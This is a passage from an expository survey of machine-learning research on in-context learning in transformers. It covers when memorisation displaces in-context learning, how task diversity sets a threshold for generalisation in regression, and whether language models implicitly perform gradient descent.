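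Two tests separated these strategies. In one, the researchers relabelled two classes at random as 0 and 1 in each prompt, so the model had to use the examples to answer correctly. In the other, the prompt contained no image of the right class, so the model had to rely on memory. Accuracy on the first test rose early in training and then declined, while accuracy on the second rose slowly. The training loss kept falling throughout, so the decline was not visible in the loss curve. Earlier experiments with the same set-up had seen no decline, having stopped at 500,000 steps, before accuracy on the first test peaked. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps.

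In-context learning lasted longer when the training data had more classes, probably because each class then appears less often and is harder to memorise. Making the network deeper did not make it last longer. Making some classes far more common than others, as words are in real text, caused in-context learning to appear later and decline more slowly, but an extreme imbalance prevented it altogether. A penalty on large weights reduced the decline and, at the right strength, seemed to eliminate it. Singh and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that circuits for in-context learning and for memorisation compete within the network.

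### How many rules the training data must contain

The same competition exists in linear regression if the training prompts reuse a limited set of hidden rules. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained 8-layer transformers on 8-dimensional problems with up to 16 noisy examples. They drew $M$ rules $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(M)}$ in advance and used only these. The lowest possible training loss then belongs to a predictor that remembers all $M$ rules and averages them, giving rule $m$ a weight proportional to

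$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \left(y_j - w^{(m)}\cdot x_j\right)^2\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, 0.25 in these experiments. Ridge regression, which assumes that any rule is possible, does better on rules outside the set.

Suppose a network with $d = 1$ is trained only on the rules 1 and 3, and a prompt contains 16 copies of the example $(1, 2.2)$. The memorising predictor estimates the rule as 3.00, because 3 fits each copy slightly better than 1 and this advantage accumulates over the 16 copies. Ridge regression estimates 2.17.

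With up to about 64 training rules, the transformers behaved like the memorising predictor and failed on new rules. With more, they moved towards ridge regression and did much better on new rules than the memorising predictor. The effect of further training at a fixed number of rules changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Below it, more training data made the network more like the memorising predictor, and above it, more like ridge regression. Networks above the threshold thus generalise because training does not reach the minimum of the training loss. For this data, a proof that training converges to the global minimum would guarantee the solution that fails on new rules.

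In smaller networks of four layers, the two solutions appeared one after the other. With 1,024 rules or fewer, a network first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. The time of closest approach grew roughly as $M^{0.47}$, where $M$ is the number of rules, so four times as many rules nearly doubled it. Above about 2,900 rules, networks trained for 2 million steps did not move away, and behaved much like networks with an unlimited supply of rules. Stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step, lowered this threshold, consistent with the effect of the weight penalty on the character task. Larger networks had a higher threshold, presumably because they can memorise more.

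*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) offers one explanation for both kinds of result. It treats a network's predictions as a weighted average of a memorising and a generalising predictor, with weights that depend on how well each predictor fits the training data seen so far and how complex it is. The generalising predictor dominates early because it is simpler, but as data accumulates, the memorising predictor's better fit outweighs its complexity. More distinct rules make the memorising predictor more complex, which delays the switch. This account closely matched transformers' predictions throughout training without access to their parameters. It describes which solution a network will favour and when, but not the circuits that implement it.

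### Whether language models run gradient descent

In 2022 Dai and colleagues proposed that language models implicitly perform gradient descent on the examples in their prompts. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) disputes this. It objects that the regression experiments train networks directly to learn from input-label pairs in their prompts, while language models train on ordinary text, so the regression results may not carry over to them. It also argues that the hand-built weights have properties that the weights of real language models lack.

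Its tests used LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. In-context learning and gradient descent differed in how sensitive they were to the order of the examples. A gradient step on a whole set of examples adds up their contributions, so their order cannot matter. Putting examples in the prompt also changed the model's output probabilities differently than taking actual gradient steps on the same examples, and the differences varied with the dataset and the number of examples.

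These tests count against the claim that in-context learning is equivalent to fine-tuning the language model itself. The gradient step in the 2022 construction instead updates a small linear model that exists only in the layer's activations, so a language model could fail the tests and still contain such a procedure. This version of the claim is harder to test because researchers would first have to find the small model.

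*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) further weakened the earlier evidence by finding that untrained models, which cannot learn from examples, scored about as high as trained ones on the usual measures of similarity to gradient descent. It also pointed out that when a network processes a prompt, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, whereas an ordinary gradient step changes early layers using information from later ones. A variant of gradient descent without this mismatch resembled in-context learning considerably more. This partly restored the case, but the evidence is still only a similarity score, and the variant was designed to be more similar.
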